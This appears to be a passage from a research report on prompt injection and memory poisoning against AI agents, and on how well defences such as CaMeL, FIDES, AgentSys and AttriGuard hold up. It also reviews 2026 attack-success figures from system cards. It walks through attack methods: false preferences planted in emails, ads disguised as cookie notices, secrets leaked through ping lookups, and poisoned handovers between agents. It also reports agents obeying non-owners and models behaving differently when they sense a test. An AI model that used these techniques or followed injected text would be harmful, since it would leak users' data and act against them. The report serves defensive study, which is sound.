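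The agent's design also affects how likely it is to act on what it has stored. Dash and colleagues tested OpenClaw and Hermes on the same model, and Hermes was far more likely to do so. Hermes loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when it runs a search. OpenClaw's rate may therefore be low partly because it never retrieved the entry. In MemHarmBench, switching agents changed the adoption rate by 12 to 17 points, while switching models changed it by only 1 to 3. But the model can also make a large difference, since Leong changed only the model and found rates as far apart as 1 in 10 and 10 in 10.

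The attacks weaken only a little over time. In experiments with Claude Code, Wang and colleagues inserted four unrelated sessions between the attack and the test. Among cases where the agent had initially retained the rule, adoption fell from 70 to 60 percent with GPT-5 and from 62.5 to 50 percent with Gemini. In MemoryDojo's mixed sequences, reach declined over later sessions with four of the systems but stayed at around 15 percent with Letta, even more than 30 sessions after the attack.

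An agent that never stores hostile text should be safe from attacks through memory, but it is hard to verify that none was stored. When Wang and colleagues hid the instruction in an image on a web page, the agent made the attacker's choice in six runs even though a check for a retained rule had found none. The check may have missed a reworded version, or the influence may have survived somewhere other than memory.

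### Memory poisoning in real products

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. The false memory appeared in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi. They had chosen attacks that had already worked in their simulations, so these figures show that the problem exists in live products but don't measure how common it is. They checked only whether the assistant saved the memory.

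The best-documented attempts outside the laboratory have come from marketing departments. In February, Microsoft (2026) described a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. On some sites, the request also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different examples among links in email traffic. They came from 31 real businesses, one of them a security vendor, in more than a dozen industries, including finance and health. Free software had made the buttons easy to add.

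The report counts attempts, but not how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the message. Effects varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several reported behaviours in its own Copilot. Still, a single successful click could bias an assistant's advice for months, and a biased recommendation is much harder to notice than a missing invoice.

This method also gets around any ranking of sources, because pressing the button puts the company's words in the user's own message, even though the user may never have read them. A model that ranked its sources perfectly could still follow those words as the user's instructions, and a memory system that correctly recorded the source of each entry would list the user.

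## Which defences act at which stage, and what does each miss?

Most defences against prompt injection assume that the user's own message is trustworthy. Few of the defences below would stop the "Summarize with AI" buttons, because the buttons break that assumption. The defences target the more common case, in which hostile text arrives in an email, a web page or a tool result.

A defence can act when the agent reads text that may contain an injection, when the model interprets that text, or when the agent tries to use a tool. Monitors that read the agent's reasoning act between the last two stages. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (*AGENTSYS*, 2026) and He and colleagues compared many defences on AgentDojo. The table gives their results for AgentDojo's default attack, which poses as a message from the user. The last column covers runs with no attack. Each cell shows the rate without the defence,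 then with it.

| Defence | What it does | Model | Attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | GPT-4o-mini | 30.7% → 35.2% | 63.5% → 59.9% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.0% → 34.8% | 57.6% → 56.5% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | Llama 3 8B | 10.9% → 0% | 35.3% → 17.6% |
| SecAlign | Trains the model | Llama 3 8B | 10.9% → 0% | 35.3% → 23.5% |
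| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model | Llama 3.3 70B | 22.1% → 0.8% | 59.8% → 78.3% |
| PIGuard | Screens what the agent reads | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.0% → 1.4% | 57.6% → 34.8% |
| PromptArmor | Screens what the agent reads | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.0% → 0.5% | 57.6% → 54.3% |
| AgentSys | Isolates outside text | GPT-4o-mini | 30.7% → 0.8% | 63.5% → 64.4% |
| AttriGuard | Tests what caused a tool call | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.0% → 0% | 57.6% → 67.4% |
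| AttriGuard | Tests what caused a tool call | Llama 3.3 70B | 22.1% → 0% | 59.8% → 54.3% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the plan outside the model | GPT-4o-mini | 30.7% → 0% | 63.5% → 30.0% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the plan outside the model | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.0% → 0% | 57.6% → 38.0% |

The GPT-4o-mini rows come from Wen and colleagues and the rest from He and colleagues. Each team was also presenting its own defence (AgentSys and AttriGuard respectively) and had more reason to get that one working well. Neither team adapted the attack to the defence being tested, so every defence looks stronger in these results than it should.

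### Marking outside text and training models to ignore its commands

Spotlighting, which marks or encodes outside text, has low overhead but had little effect in these tests. It depends on the model respecting the marks, and Ye and colleagues found that models often judge a source by how the text sounds. Prompt sandwiching, which also has low overhead, repeats the user's request after the outside text. It halved the attack's success rate on GPT-4o-mini, to 14.7 percent, but reduced it only from 33.0 to 28.3 percent on Gemini.

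StruQ and SecAlign change the model instead. StruQ trains it on examples with separate slots for the instruction and the data, so that it learns to follow only the instruction slot. SecAlign trains it to prefer responses that follow the user's instruction over those that follow the injected one. Both stopped every attack in the table, but the model also completed fewer tasks. The percentages correspond to 12 of 34 tasks completed without a defence, 6 with StruQ and 8 with SecAlign, so the difference between the two methods is too small to show which preserves more of the model's ability to complete tasks.

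Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, seems to improve both security and usefulness. He and colleagues attribute most of the gain in completed tasks to formatting. The original Llama model often made small errors in its tool calls, such as leaving out a bracket, and the extra training fixed this. A model that already writes its calls correctly would probably gain much less.

Training also protects better against familiar attacks than unfamiliar ones. He et al. gave an automated attacker up to 200 attempts at each of 61 AgentDojo cases. Its success rate against Meta SecAlign was 24.6 percent, compared with 1.6 percent for fixed attacks.

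### Screening what the agent reads

A screen checks outside text before the main model sees it. PIGuard is a small classifier trained to flag injections, while PromptArmor uses an ordinary language model to find and remove them. Gemini completed over a third fewer tasks with PIGuard, because a screen that flags harmless text withholds information the agent needs. PromptArmor lowered task completion by only about three points and stopped nearly all injections.

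That result depended on the attack being familiar. An injection worded as a routine company procedure got past PromptArmor. The automated attacker beat PromptArmor in 29.5 percent of the Gemini cases and PIGuard in 52.5 percent. The invoice email, which contains no command, would be even harder to screen.

### Keeping outside text away from the main agent

In undefended runs with four tool calls, Wen and colleagues found that injections arriving in the first round succeeded 61 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent in the second and 6 percent in the third. Different tasks put the injection in different rounds, which may account for some of the difference, but the pattern fits the idea that injected text has more chances to work the longer it stays in the context.

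AgentSys keeps raw tool results out of the main agent's context. When a task involves reading an email, the main agent first lists the fields it needs, such as the sender and invoice number. A temporary worker agent then reads the email and returns a short record with those fields. If the worker requests an action with side effects, such as sending a message, another model compares the request with the user's task without seeing the email. If the request fails this check, a sanitiser deletes instruction-like text from the email and the worker starts again.

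Isolation alone cut the attack success rate from 30.7 to 2.2 percent, whereas the checks without isolation left it at 8.6 percent. But isolation alone lowered task completion to 56.1 percent. The full system recovered this loss by letting workers retry, but it used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent. An automated attacker that kept refining its text raised the attack success rate only to 2.1 percent overall, but to 6.9 percent on the banking tasks.

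The remaining gap is in the returned record. Wen and colleagues call the returned values "schema-validated", but the check they describe only tests whether the record is well-formed, not whether it contains the requested fields and nothing else. Even a record that passed both tests could contain false information. If the main agent asks for the client's billing preferences, a false preference supplied by the attacker fits the field.

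### Asking why the agent wants to act

When the agent proposes a tool call, AttriGuard tests whether outside text caused it. It rewrites the tool results so that they keep their information but no longer act as instructions. Structured data becomes plain sentences, and a command becomes a report that the text contains a command. The same model then chooses its next step again, with the same earlier actions but the rewritten results. If it proposes an equivalent call, the program runs the original one. Otherwise, the program blocks the original call and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

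AttriGuard's results depend on how strong its rewriting is. On GPT-4.1-mini, the mildest version let 12.2 percent of attacks through, while the standard version stopped them all but lowered the share of tasks completed from 76.5 to 70.6 percent. On Gemini, AttriGuard lengthened the average run from 11 to 32 seconds. It also seems to have made Gemini complete more tasks, but it adds an instruction about grouping tool calls, which may have helped for reasons unrelated to security.

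The automated attacker succeeded against AttriGuard in 6.6 percent of the Gemini cases and 9.8 percent of the Llama cases, the lowest rates of any defence in that test. The Gemini figure comes from only 61 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 3 to 16 percent.

AttriGuard is best at catching commands, because rewriting a command weakens it. A false statement can survive because the rewriting is supposed to preserve facts. The invoice email already reads like a report about the user's preferences, so the agent might well propose the same forwarding from the original and the rewritten version. The AttriGuard paper also excludes attacks that only change the agent's written answer.

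### Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds on a split that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans without seeing outside text, and another reads outside text but cannot use tools. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL connects the two. The planner writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy, which is a small function written by the developer, checks the tags and allows or denies the call.

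Suppose the user asks the assistant to send this month's invoice to a client, and to send a copy to another address if a reply asks for one. One of the replies is from the attacker.

1. The planner sees the user's request and the list of tools, but no emails. It writes a program that finds the invoice, looks up the client's address, sends the invoice, fetches the replies, asks the reader for any extra address, and sends a copy to it.
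2. The interpreter runs the first half. The client's address comes from the user's own client list, which the developer has marked as trusted, so the policy allows the email.
3. The interpreter fetches the replies and stores them in a variable. The planner does not see them, so nothing in them can add a step to the program.
4. The quarantined reader sees the replies, including the attacker's. It believes the false preference and returns the attacker's address. If the email had also told it to delete the inbox, nothing would happen, because the reader has no tools and the program has no such step.
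5. The interpreter tags the address as coming from an untrusted email. Before the second message goes out, the policy checks whether the recipient comes from a trusted source. It doesn't, so the answer is "deny". A confidentiality rule would stop the message as well, because the attacker is not among the people allowed to read the invoice.

Separating the two models is not enough by itself. By step 4 the attacker has chosen the recipient of an email that the user's plan does contain, and only the tags reveal this. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call protecting the plan "control-flow integrity" and protecting the values in it "data-flow security".

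For payments, Nikolaou and colleagues write the corresponding rule in a logic that covers every possible run of the program:

Always(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

An extension of CaMeL checks the agent's program against a set of rules before it runs. For example, a rule may say that whenever the agent pays someone, neither the recipient nor the amount can come from an untrusted source. The extension can also enforce the order of steps, such as requiring approval before a risky action. Policies that check one call at a time do not naturally express such requirements.

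#### What the rules cost

The rule that stops the attacker would also stop a genuine request. If the real client asked for a copy to go to an accountant, the accountant's address would also come from an email. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a worked example in which the address taken from an email is correct but still carries the untrusted label.

CaMeL roughly halved the number of tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed and cut Gemini's by a third. Gemini runs with CaMeL took 165 seconds on average and used more than ten times as many input tokens as undefended runs. Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeL, with and without their extension, on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. CaMeL without the extension completed 49. In 22 tasks, both versions allowed the plan but it failed to complete the task, and a stronger planner would probably fix many of these. In another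 17, both versions blocked the plan for breaking a rule. Better models may help less with these, because the task itself may require the agent to use an untrusted value.

### Labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that lets the planner choose one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or ask an isolated model a question about it.

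Every value has a confidentiality label, the set of people who may read it, and an integrity label, the set of people who may have influenced it. For a value made from x and y,

readers(xy) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(xy) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y).

FIDES allows a message only when everyone who will receive it may read the contents. If the user and the client may read an invoice, and the user and a bookkeeper may read a note about it, only the user may read a message that combines the two. FIDES also allows a consequential tool call only when trusted data led to it. If a stranger wrote part of a message, the stranger counts as one of its writers. The simplest version of FIDES uses only two integrity labels, trusted and untrusted.

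On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES reduced that to 21 with its rules off and to none with them on. AgentDojo's checker counted three successes with the rules on, but the researchers judged these to be errors or actions their policy permits. As with CaMeL, hiding the text helps a great deal, but the guarantee comes from the rules.

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8 percent more tasks than a basic agent that follows the same rules but lacks the means to work around them. But FIDES completes only about 52 percent of tasks, compared with about 82 percent for an agent under no rules, when results are weighted by the number of tasks in each suite. A better model recovers some of this loss. On the travel tasks, FIDES completed 41 percent with GPT-4o and 68 percent with OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model.

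### False content inside a permitted action

An attacker who cannot change the plan can still corrupt the data that passes through it. Costa and colleagues describe a user who wants to send a colleague a summary of three emails. One email contains an instruction to write an empty summary, and the isolated model follows it. The agent then uses the right tool to send an empty message to the right person, which the rule in their example allows. A stricter rule could also require the message text to be trusted, but then the agent could never send a summary of a stranger's email.

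FIDES can limit what an injection can do by restricting the reader's answer. A "yes" or "no" carries one bit of information, too little to hold an injected command or a stolen document, so a developer may decide to let the planner act on it. But a wrong answer can still do harm. If the reader wrongly reports that a client has disputed an invoice, the agent could cancel the invoice. The reasoning hijacking attacks on spam filters changed this kind of answer.

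Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are more exposed. Foerster and colleagues gave such an agent a complete plan in advance, with branches for whatever it might find, such as a cookie notice to close. They then disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The reader reported a notice, so the agent followed its plan and clicked through to the attacker's site. A policy can't easily prevent this, because a click at given coordinates might close a window or delete a file. The researchers tried checking the reader's answers against the page's underlying code and against a second model, and built attacks on the weak points of each check.

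### Tasks whose instructions are in a document

If a user asks an agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a file, FIDES treats everything after the agent opens the file as untrusted, and its rules then block the payment. Costa and colleagues count such failures as intended behaviour, which they are from a security point of view, but the agent still can't complete the user's task.

Estimates of how often this matters depend on the definition. Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as data dependent, meaning that the right actions depend on what the tools return. Most of these are in the banking and Slack suites. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, cite a count of six tasks that need a new plan or policy partway through. The figures are compatible if a plan with branches can handle most of the 20. Xiang and colleagues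 argue that AgentDojo makes fixed plans look better than they are, because real work is full of small surprises. An agent fixing a program can't know in advance which files it will need, and one missing component can make the whole plan useless.

Agents can plan for surprises only up to a point. The screen-operating agents' plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Even so, on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, they kept at most 57 percent of the performance of ordinary agents running on frontier models.

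### Handovers and memory

CaMeL's protection can also fail between agents that each use it correctly. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a coordinating agent asked one agent to fetch job applicants' details from a database and another to send a summary to a colleague. An injection in the database could not affect the plans of the coordinator or the fetching agent. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the sending agent, whose planner treated the whole request as the user's words and wrote a plan that also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

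Their fix sends instructions and data through separate channels, so the receiving planner never sees the summary. On an extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent used it separately, and never with the new protocol. The vulnerability is therefore real, but the benchmark's attacks rarely exploited it. Agents complete fewer tasks with the protocol, though the loss is modest with the strongest models. The researchers switched off CaMeL's data policies for these tests, and a rule about recipients might have stopped the email.

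Memory entries can also lose the record of where they came from, so some defences add a cryptographic signature to each entry to show which component wrote it. Rahman and Kim point out that a signature proves who wrote an entry but not that the entry is true, so a hijacked plugin with write permission can sign a false one. Filters that look for suspicious wording can instead reject legitimate entries. The filter Rahman and Kim tested blocked 33 to 50 percent of legitimate operations, while their log of completed safety steps blocked none.

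### Better models or tighter limits?

Researchers disagree about where the main protection should be. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, argues that developers should treat the model as untrusted, as an operating system treats the programs it runs. A phone, for example, denies an app access to another app's files without first checking whether the app is malicious. The strongest argument for this view is that such a limit works even if nobody predicted the attack, and works equally well if the model makes a mistake.

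The history of defences that rely on a model's judgement also supports this. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks have defeated many published defences. The paper on systems security notes that the same thing happened earlier to defences for image-recognition models, and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past a model trained to separate instructions from data.

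The argument for improving models is that people want agents to work on the open web, and nobody can write a complete plan for that. Anthropic, describing its browser agent at the launch of Claude Opus 4.5, gives the example of an assistant that reads recent emails and drafts replies to meeting requests. To prepare the model for such work, the company trains it on simulated web pages containing injections and rewards it for refusing them. It also adds classifiers that scan whatever the model reads. The improved safeguards cut an adaptive attacker's success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0 to 1.4 percent. A capable model might also notice that an advertisement is posing as a cookie notice, which no rule about clicks can do.

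Limits also depend on people writing the rules correctly. Claude Code once required approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for `ping`, which looks harmless, so an injection could leak passwords and keys by hiding them in the address that `ping` looked up. In *INFUSE* (2026), which tests command-line agents, neither a CaMeL-style control nor Progent, a tool-permission system, measurably reduced attacks, but Meta SecAlign did.

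Defenders of system limits can reasonably reply that *INFUSE* itself limits that result to its own adaptations of the two controls, and that permission to run shell commands is permission to do almost anything. *The Framing Gap* (2026) found the reverse in a test that used web pages to try to make an agent reveal a secret. A model trained with SecAlign leaked it in 32.5 percent of attacks that reframed the request, while splitting the agent into a planner and a reader with no access to the secret closed the gap. Isolation seems to work well when the reader lacks something the attack needs, but poorly when one permitted tool can do everything.

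Each side also concedes part of the other's case. Anthropic says that a 1 percent success rate is still a meaningful risk and that no browser agent is immune. The systems paper accepts that robust models help the other defences, and that enforcing a policy perfectly doesn't help if the policy doesn't match what the user meant. They disagree mainly about whether an agent should ever take a serious action on the model's judgement alone. For payments and private data, the case against doing so seems stronger, because an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

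For tasks that no fixed rule can cover, Xiang and colleagues propose letting a model decide whether a change of plan is reasonable, but giving it only a short, structured description of the change and not the web page that prompted it. The check in AgentSys already works much like this, although the tool calls it examines can still contain an attacker's words in their arguments. Xiang and colleagues would leave some cases to a person or to company policy. If a coding agent reads a troubleshooting page with instructions to install a package that looks relevant but is malicious, even a perfect model may be unable to detect the danger, and people install such packages too.

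## How vulnerable are the systems in use in 2026?

Developers of the leading models now combine several of these defences and publish how often attacks still succeed. Success rates depend heavily on the attacker. In Anthropic's September system card, a known attack had about a 0.1 percent chance of hijacking Claude Fable 5.1 in one attempt. An automated attacker that had practised on the test scenarios succeeded in 57 percent of its attempts in a coding test of the same product.

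Anthropic (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026) and OpenAI (*GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026) have since released newer models. The figures below are for their predecessors, and the newer models may do better or worse.

### A benchmark built from public competitions

The most useful comparison between developers comes from Gray Swan, which runs public competitions in which people try to make AI systems misbehave. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 19 such competitions and 8.5 million conversations with the models under attack. From the competitions on indirect injection, the company selected about 1,800 attacks that had worked on several models. These attacks are designed to make an agent leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or send money.

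Anthropic reports that when attackers had 15 attempts against Fable 5.1, at least one succeeded 1.0 percent of the time. Among other developers' models in its comparison, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, at 9.2 percent, and most of the others were between 24 and 53 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 8.5 percent for Astra, down from 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's comparison presumably did not include Astra, since 8.5 percent is lower than Gemini's 9.2 percent.

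The trend is clearly downward. The ranking is less certain because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without the classifiers that Anthropic uses to detect injections, but tested Astra with its safeguards on. Anthropic believes that Gray Swan tested other developers' models through their public services, which may also have had safeguards.

Anthropic's comparison also leaves out any model that contestants had attacked directly, because attacks tailored to a model work better on it. This makes the comparison fairer, but every model in it faced attacks written for other models. The 1.0 percent therefore measures how well existing attacks transfer to Fable 5.1, and attacks tailored to Fable 5.1 would probably succeed more often.

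### What fifteen attempts add

If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The last column of this table applies the formula to Anthropic's single-attempt rates:

| Model | One attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 | Formula for 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
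| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The measured rates are lower because the attempts don't all have the same chance, as in CAISI's repeated attacks, and several successes in one scenario count only once. (For Fable 5.1, the gap may be only rounding. Five attacks succeeded in 7,124 runs, which is 0.07 percent, and the formula then gives 1.0 percent.)

Other tests in the same card show the effect more strongly. In a browser test with 110 scenarios and ten attempts at each, 29 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 without the injection safeguards. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, those 29 would have been spread over about 26 scenarios, but they came from only ten. In the first of two coding tests, the attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios and succeeded in 9.26 percent of them. If that rate applied equally to all the scenarios, the attacker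 would be expected to succeed at least once in every scenario, but in nine of them no attempt succeeded.

This clustering matters when an attacker targets many people at once. Anthropic points out that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it. A success rate of 0.1 percent would mean an average of one victim per thousand inboxes. But if most of the variation between runs comes from the text and the situation, as it did for the agents without reasoning that Jia and colleagues tested, the email is more likely to compromise no agents or many than just one.

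### Fable 5.1 in three kinds of work

Anthropic tested coding, computer use (in which the agent works a screen with a mouse and keyboard) and browsing separately. These are the results for Fable 5.1, with thinking on:

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Success per attempt, without → with safeguards | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first attacker | 200 | 9.26% → 2.05% | 31 → 18 of 40 |
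| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% → 12.80% | 38 → 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% → 0.07% | 2 → 2 of 14 |
| Browser use | 10 | 2.64% → 0% | 10 → 0 of 110 |

In the first three tests, the safeguards were classifiers that checked tool results for injections. The browser test used Anthropic's auto mode, which adds a second classifier that can block dangerous tool calls. No attack got through auto mode in the 110 scenarios tested, but a sample of that size can't rule out that about 3 percent of similar scenarios are vulnerable.

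#### The model that actually answered

The coding figures for Fable 5.1 mostly measure Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that also answered many requests in place of Opus 5. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier sent it 95 percent of the requests that received a valid response in the first test and about 64 percent in the second. Every successful attack was in a request that Opus 4.8 answered, and none succeeded in the 369 requests in the first test or the 2,826 in the second that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

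Fable 5.1 may therefore be much harder to hijack than the table suggests. But the classifier had already diverted the requests that looked most like hacking, and those may have included the most effective attacks. The table's figures are still the relevant ones for users, because the product includes the fallback. A safeguard against people misusing the model for hacking seems to have made hijacking more likely by passing hostile text to a weaker model. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

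The browser test shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Sessions fell back to Opus 4.8 in 11 percent of attempts, or about 120. Of those, 20 succeeded, or about one in six, and they made up most of the 29 successful attacks in the test.

Opus 4.8's results also show, though not by design, how much the attacker matters. When it was the fallback for Fable 5.1 on Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, attacks on it succeeded once in 1,653 runs (0.06 percent). The rate was 9.77 percent against the first coding attacker and nearly 90 percent against the stronger one, the latter calculated by dividing the successes by the share of requests Opus 4.8 received. The scenarios differed too, but a company that had seen only the benchmark result would have had little warning of the higher rates.

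#### Figures that changed while the model did not

Comparing results from different system cards is risky. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the June card, quotes an attack success rate of 0.41 percent for Fable 5 in coding. In September, Anthropic reported 9.70 percent, more than 20 times as high, for the same model and number of attempts per scenario.

The September tests were the first to include fallbacks, and Opus 4.8 handled 99 percent of Fable 5's requests. The fallbacks can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.8's own rate in the June card was only 2.09 percent. The attacker or the test settings had probably changed as well.

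#### The weak point moves

The success of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model released in February, depended heavily on the kind of work it was doing. According to VentureBeat, attacks on it in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, even without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded 78.6 percent of the time without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

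By September, the order had reversed in Anthropic's adaptive tests, with Fable 5.1 far more vulnerable in coding than in computer use. On Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, computer use was still more vulnerable. Attacks on it had a 4.1 percent success rate within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3 percent for coding. The most dangerous kind of work therefore depends on the attacker as well as the model, so a developer can't safely identify it from one test and assume it won't change.

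Browser agents seem to have become much better at resisting prompt injection. VentureBeat reports that in May, 31.5 percent of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 without safeguards and 0.5 percent with them. In September, the figures for Fable 5.1 were 2.64 percent and zero. Part of the difference may come from the test, which used 129 environments in May and 110 in September. More capable models were not always safer. Without safeguards, only 0.28 percent of attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, which is less capable than Fable 5.1.

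### OpenAI's and Google's own tests

OpenAI measures injection with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses in training. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23 percent of the indirect attacks and GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 percent, so the failure rate fell from 3.77 to 0.21 percent. Other models in these families did not do as well as Astra:

| Model | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% |
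| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% |

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* is the source of the figures for Terra and Luna, and *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) is the source of the one for GPT-6 Sol. If the October test of GPT-6 Sol was the same as the September test of Astra, GPT-6 Sol failed nearly 14 times as often. A customer who chose GPT-6 Sol after reading about Astra's result would get roughly the protection of the previous generation.

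Direct attacks now almost never work in these tests. They succeeded about 0.05 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.01 percent against both GPT-6 models. Readers of a product announcement that quotes only these rates learn little about how vulnerable an agent is when it reads email from strangers.

Astra's 0.21 percent probably flatters it, because OpenAI trained Astra against attacks from GPT-Red. Gray Swan's benchmark is a more independent test. For 8.5 percent of attackers to succeed within 15 attempts, the average attempt must succeed at least 0.6 percent of the time, about three times the internal rate. (The formula above gives 0.6 percent if all attempts have the same chance, and any clustering would make the true rate higher.)

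OpenAI's testing has become more demanding. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services such as email. OpenAI has since retired that test because recent models nearly always pass it.

SecurityWeek reported in 2025 that an adaptive attack on an email assistant succeeded 99.8 percent of the time with Gemini 2.0 and 53.6 percent with Gemini 2.5. Google's figures are harder to compare with those above because both models are now old and the attacker refined its text against the model under test, which Gray Swan's benchmark does not allow.

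The evidence on Gemini 4 is more indirect. *FrontierBreach*, from PromptArmor, a security company that shares its name with the screening defence, tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The company says this is the only known benchmark in which attacks have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon, though it has an interest in finding weaknesses that others miss. If the company is right, Gemini 4 Carbon resists most public attacks but can still be hijacked during realistic work.

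### What the percentages leave out

A company's probability of suffering a breach depends not only on these figures but also on who attacks it, how often, and what its agents can do. Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests are harsher than real life, because real attackers usually can't practise on the system they are targeting, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Success rates also give a trivial success the same weight as a stolen database. When Anthropic checked the successful browser attacks by hand, it found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

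The tests may also understate the models' vulnerability, because they take place in simulated environments and a model that recognises a test may behave more carefully than it would in real use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2's general behaviour, 43 percent of transcripts showed internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. The audit did not test prompt injection, so it is not evidence that the injection figures are wrong. But cheema's complaint that Anthropic barely estimates how much this awareness changes behaviour would matter for injection tests too.

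A larger omission from Anthropic's injection tests is memory. The tests cover coding, tool use, computer use and browsing, but don't measure whether hostile text enters an agent's memory and changes what it does in a later session. The MemoryDojo results suggest that a low attack success rate in a single-session test may not hold when an agent keeps memory across sessions.

Researchers have studied messages between agents a little more. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task alongside a simulated message board that already contained messages urging them to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84 percent of runs and followed the instructions in 52 percent. Astra engaged with it in 27 percent and never followed the instructions.

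This is a large improvement on a test that OpenAI deliberately revised until it provoked bad behaviour. However, the messages came from strangers, and OpenAI says its measurements don't cover communication between agents that work for the same user in the same program. When one of these agents hands work to another, a stranger's text can look as if it came from the first agent. Anthropic likewise says its automated audit of model behaviour has limited coverage of multi-agent situations and very long tasks.

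### Attacks outside the developers' tests

A perfect score on a security test can quickly become outdated. Anthropic hired an outside firm to test auto mode, the default in Claude Code since mid-August. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then built a targeted attack that worked roughly 60 to 80 percent of the time (Heaton, 2026, *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*).

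The two results are compatible. Rehberger's sample was small, and he measured one attack that he had designed to work, so his rate does not measure how often the average attack succeeds. The firm's 720 runs covered only 72 scenarios, and even if these were typical, up to about 5 percent of similar scenarios could be vulnerable. A new attack can also be of a kind the firm did not test.

Rehberger's attack did not tell the model to do anything harmful, so a classifier looking for injected instructions may have had little to detect. Under a strict definition, the attack might not count as prompt injection, but the user's agent would still have run an attacker's program.

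Other researchers have found weaknesses by working with agents less formally. *Agents of Chaos* describes eleven cases, including agents that obeyed people other than their owners, changed files and got stuck in loops. The methods included impersonation and injection through outside files and memory, two routes that the developers' percentages mostly don't cover. Cases like these can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is.

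The best-known flaw in a widely used product is probably EchoLeak, which researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. As Cross describes, it could leak data without the user doing anything, which makes it more serious than an attack that depends on a careless click. EchoLeak, Rehberger's attack and the cases in *Agents of Chaos* were all demonstrations, and none involved a criminal or a known victim.

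People use prompt injection outside research. In the clearest example, companies tried it on the public through "Summarize with AI" buttons. They were seeking better recommendations rather than trying to steal.

Evidence of financial losses is less direct. Cross cites IBM's estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. If the estimate rests on actual breaches, some companies have already lost large sums. But an average doesn't show how many breaches there were, and a few very expensive ones could produce it. It also doesn't show whether an agent with tools was involved or whether the injection would have worked without another security failure.
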